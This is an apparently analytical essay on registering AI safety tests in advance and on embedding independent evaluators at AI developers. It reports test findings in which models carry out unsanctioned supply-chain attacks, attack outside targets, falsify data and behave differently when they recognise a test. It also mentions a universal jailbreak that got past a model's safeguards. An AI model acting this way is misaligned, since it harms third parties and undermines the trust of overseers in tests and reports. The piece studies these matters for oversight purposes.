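In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. Such evaluators could find tests that a developer ran privately and never registered, which no registry can reveal by itself. If Larkfield ran 20 tests before registering 12 of them, someone with access to its internal records might find the other eight.

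Later that month Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. President Trump used it to encourage companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The article adds that nobody had settled who would pay the evaluators, how much they would see or how they would report. The companies have since settled some of these questions themselves.

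| Arrangement | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (highest of three tiers) | Six staff, with about the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public |
| Anthropic's middle tier | More information than the lowest tier | No approval needed; similar rules on redactions |
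| SecureBio at Anthropic (lowest tier) | Narrow investigations, starting with the chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months; selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and researchers | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |

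METR's terms at Anthropic are much better than those for its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, when OpenAI's staff had to approve what METR published. The Anthropic terms seem to have been hard to get, since Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

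OpenAI signed its agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. One restriction that could matter a great deal is that if an OpenAI employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say that it refused.

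Four months is still long by recent standards. OpenAI says Apollo had three days to test GPT-6 Astra before its release. Apollo found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo did not consider low rates like this substantial evidence either way, because it had so little time and Astra so often generated statements that it was being tested.

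Apollo has also done something close to registering an outline of its new assessment. It announced that it would examine four claims: that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it inside OpenAI, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. It also promised to name any questions it couldn't assess. Because Apollo listed the claims in advance, readers will be able to tell if its two reports leave one out.

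The companies still choose their evaluators and can pay them. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will directly fund the work of Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already runs a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would cover their own costs.

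Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, and the public evidence doesn't settle it. Other employees may still have become more cautious.

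Some security specialists doubt that such small teams can achieve much. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators station in large banks. Krell replied that banks get bigger teams with decades of experience behind them. Six people probably can't review everything, but they could do the much smaller job of comparing a list of registered tests with the company's test logs. Few outsiders could do that at all.

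### Different verdicts on GPT-6 Astra

The UK's AI Security Institute already publishes something like a reviewer's assessment. It tested GPT-6 Astra before release and supplied findings for OpenAI's model report of 3 September 2026. On 28 September it published its own report, in which the model looks considerably worse than in OpenAI's.

*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the model receives a hard hacking exercise, with a list of permitted targets and a summary of earlier failed attempts. Internet access seems to have been left on by accident. Some models then look for an open-source project that the target relies on and try to slip malicious code into it, which is known as a supply-chain attack. Other AI models simulate the internet, so nobody is harmed.

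The results sit oddly beside those of OpenAI's own shortcut test.

| | OpenAI's shortcut test | Institute's early test, in OpenAI's report | Institute's later test, in its own report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra broke the rules | 0% | 60 of 499 runs (12%) | 29.2% of runs |
| GPT-5.6 Sol broke the rules | 55.4% | Not given | 6.3% of runs |
| Astra, with clearer limits | – | 2 of 500 runs | 4 of 49 runs |

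The exact percentages for the later test come from Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5, an older OpenAI model, never completed an attack.

The most important difference is in the second row. OpenAI said Astra was better aligned than its predecessor, Sol, but its summary of the institute's work gave no figure for Sol. Readers could see that Astra sometimes misbehaved in the institute's test, but not that it might do so more often than Sol. The institute published that comparison in its own report 25 days after Astra's release began.

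The institute had also changed the test in the meantime. Astra had often recognised the early version as a simulation, so Souly and colleagues gave the model running the simulation better tools and more chances to correct its mistakes. Astra's rate was higher in the more realistic version, which counts slightly against the idea that it attacked only because it knew it was in a simulation. But the two versions may have differed in other ways, or the institute may have counted different actions as breaking the rules. Souly and colleagues think that suspecting a simulation may still explain some of the attacks, and perhaps some of the gap between Astra and Sol.

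The last row is even harder to compare. In the early test, the clearer instructions explicitly ruled out internet access, but in the later one they said only that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. The 49 later runs also came from the ten scenarios in which Astra had behaved worst during early testing. Without the extra sentence, it had completed an attack in 26 of 50 runs of those scenarios, so the sentence helped a lot. The 95% confidence interval for 4 in 49 is about 2% to 20%, and ten scenarios chosen this way are weak evidence of how often Astra would do this in general.

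The institute had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block hacking, to see how the model itself behaved. Customers, who use the model with the classifiers on, would probably see far fewer attacks. OpenAI's other evidence favours Astra. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks, its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol.

Whether Astra is better behaved than Sol therefore depends on which test a reader treats as the main one. OpenAI could have registered a main test, as drug companies register a primary outcome. Because it didn't, it could put the favourable comparisons at the front of a long report and the institute's findings much later. OpenAI left those findings out of the launch announcement, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

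The institute should register its plans too. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they sorted the attacks into stages after seeing the runs. Nothing suggests that they chose the stages to make Astra look bad, but a public plan would let OpenAI and everyone else check.

### A reviewer that cannot refuse

Turner's studies relied on FDA reviewers who had seen every trial's results. The institute can publish its own judgements, but it mostly reports on tests it ran itself. Its report on Astra doesn't identify which internal tests OpenAI left out.

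It can't stop a release either, whereas the FDA can withhold approval until a missing test is done. In April 2026, the institute's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a method that gets past a model's safeguards for many kinds of request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version. Transformer complained that the public had only OpenAI's word that the safeguards worked, and that the company had no obligation to listen to the institute.

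The institute does have some advantages over a company's own testers, such as being able to put rival models through the same test. In July 2026, AI agents in one of its evaluations took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) follows up by running a simulated version of the incident on several models. Most sometimes attacked outside targets, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so most often. The investigators warn that Claude Opus 4.8 often ran out of room for its working text, so its true attack rate could be higher than measured.

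The institute also discloses its mistakes. On 1 December it reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, could take over Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while an infrastructure fault cut off a twelfth. The institute said that a faulty router setting had let the models start further inside the network than intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists further caveats, including that nobody was defending the network and that one Windows security feature was turned off.

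News coverage can omit the caveats of even a careful report. Help Net Security gives GPT-6.2 Astra's median time as 15.4 hours and its median cost as $168. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* says in its headline that the model passed in five hours, and puts the cost at $50. The five-hour and $50 figures presumably describe the fastest run.

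According to TRT Haber, OpenAI replied that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter safeguards. The institute's statement and OpenAI's can both be true, because the institute measured what the model could do and OpenAI described what customers could get it to do. An FDA-style reviewer would want to test both the model's abilities and the safeguards on the public version.

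The European Commission has more of the necessary powers than the institute, since it can demand documents and restrict a model. It could play nearly the same role as the FDA's reviewers if it collected registered plans, compared them with the full results and published its findings. The Code does not currently provide for a public assessment of this kind.

### The case against a registry

A registry would burden small developers more than large ones, much as sponsors with few trials struggled to post results on time. The obvious answer is to exempt small developers. McKernon and colleagues would cover only models more capable than those available in 2024, and would require full entries only for the most capable models in each family.

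The extra cost to a large developer would be small. At the median price, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs on Zero Energy cost about $2,000. Building the network must have cost far more, but a developer pays for its tests whether or not it registers them. Writing the plan takes staff time, but staff should be doing much of that work anyway.

A registry could also fill up with vague plans, as trial registries have. Its staff could reject those, but they would find it harder to reject a precise plan for a bad test. An auditor who lacked the expertise to notice the test was bad might certify it, which would be worse than no audit if customers took the certificate to mean the model was safe.

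Critics can also argue that AI testing is too immature for fixed plans, and the institute's own publications support them. In July 2026 the institute (AISI) reported that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. It has also found that raising the usual limits on computing power changes how capable models appear to be. When an international network of testing bodies met in Seoul that July, it was still discussing open questions about measurement. If a regulator had made every developer use the best tests of 2025, many of those tests would now be saturated.

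But a registry doesn't need standard tests. ClinicalTrials.gov lets researchers choose their own outcomes, and a developer could choose any test as long as it named the test beforehand. The developer could also change the test and explain why, as the institute did with its supply-chain simulation. Without common standards, though, readers would struggle to compare developers' results.

The most serious objection is that developers would respond by testing less. A drug company needs trials to get its drug approved, but an AI developer can release a model with very few tests. Suppose each of Larkfield's 12 tests has an independent 10% chance of reaching a threshold that triggers extra safeguards. The chance that at least one does is 72%. If Larkfield registers and runs only four, the chance falls to 34%.

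This argument is based on incentives, not on a measured fall in testing, and developers have their own reasons to look for dangers. Still, a rule should not punish honest testers, so it should penalize developers for hiding results and never for reporting alarming ones.

Regulators could also set a minimum for what developers must assess. The EU's Code already requires signatories to assess four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over the model. Larkfield could still choose an easy test for each, so it would help if outsiders chose some. OpenAI did not design the institute's supply-chain test and could not quietly drop it once the institute had the model. But OpenAI could refuse the institute access to its next model. If the registry entry for that model had to list the outside bodies that would test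 it, a refusal would be public before the release.
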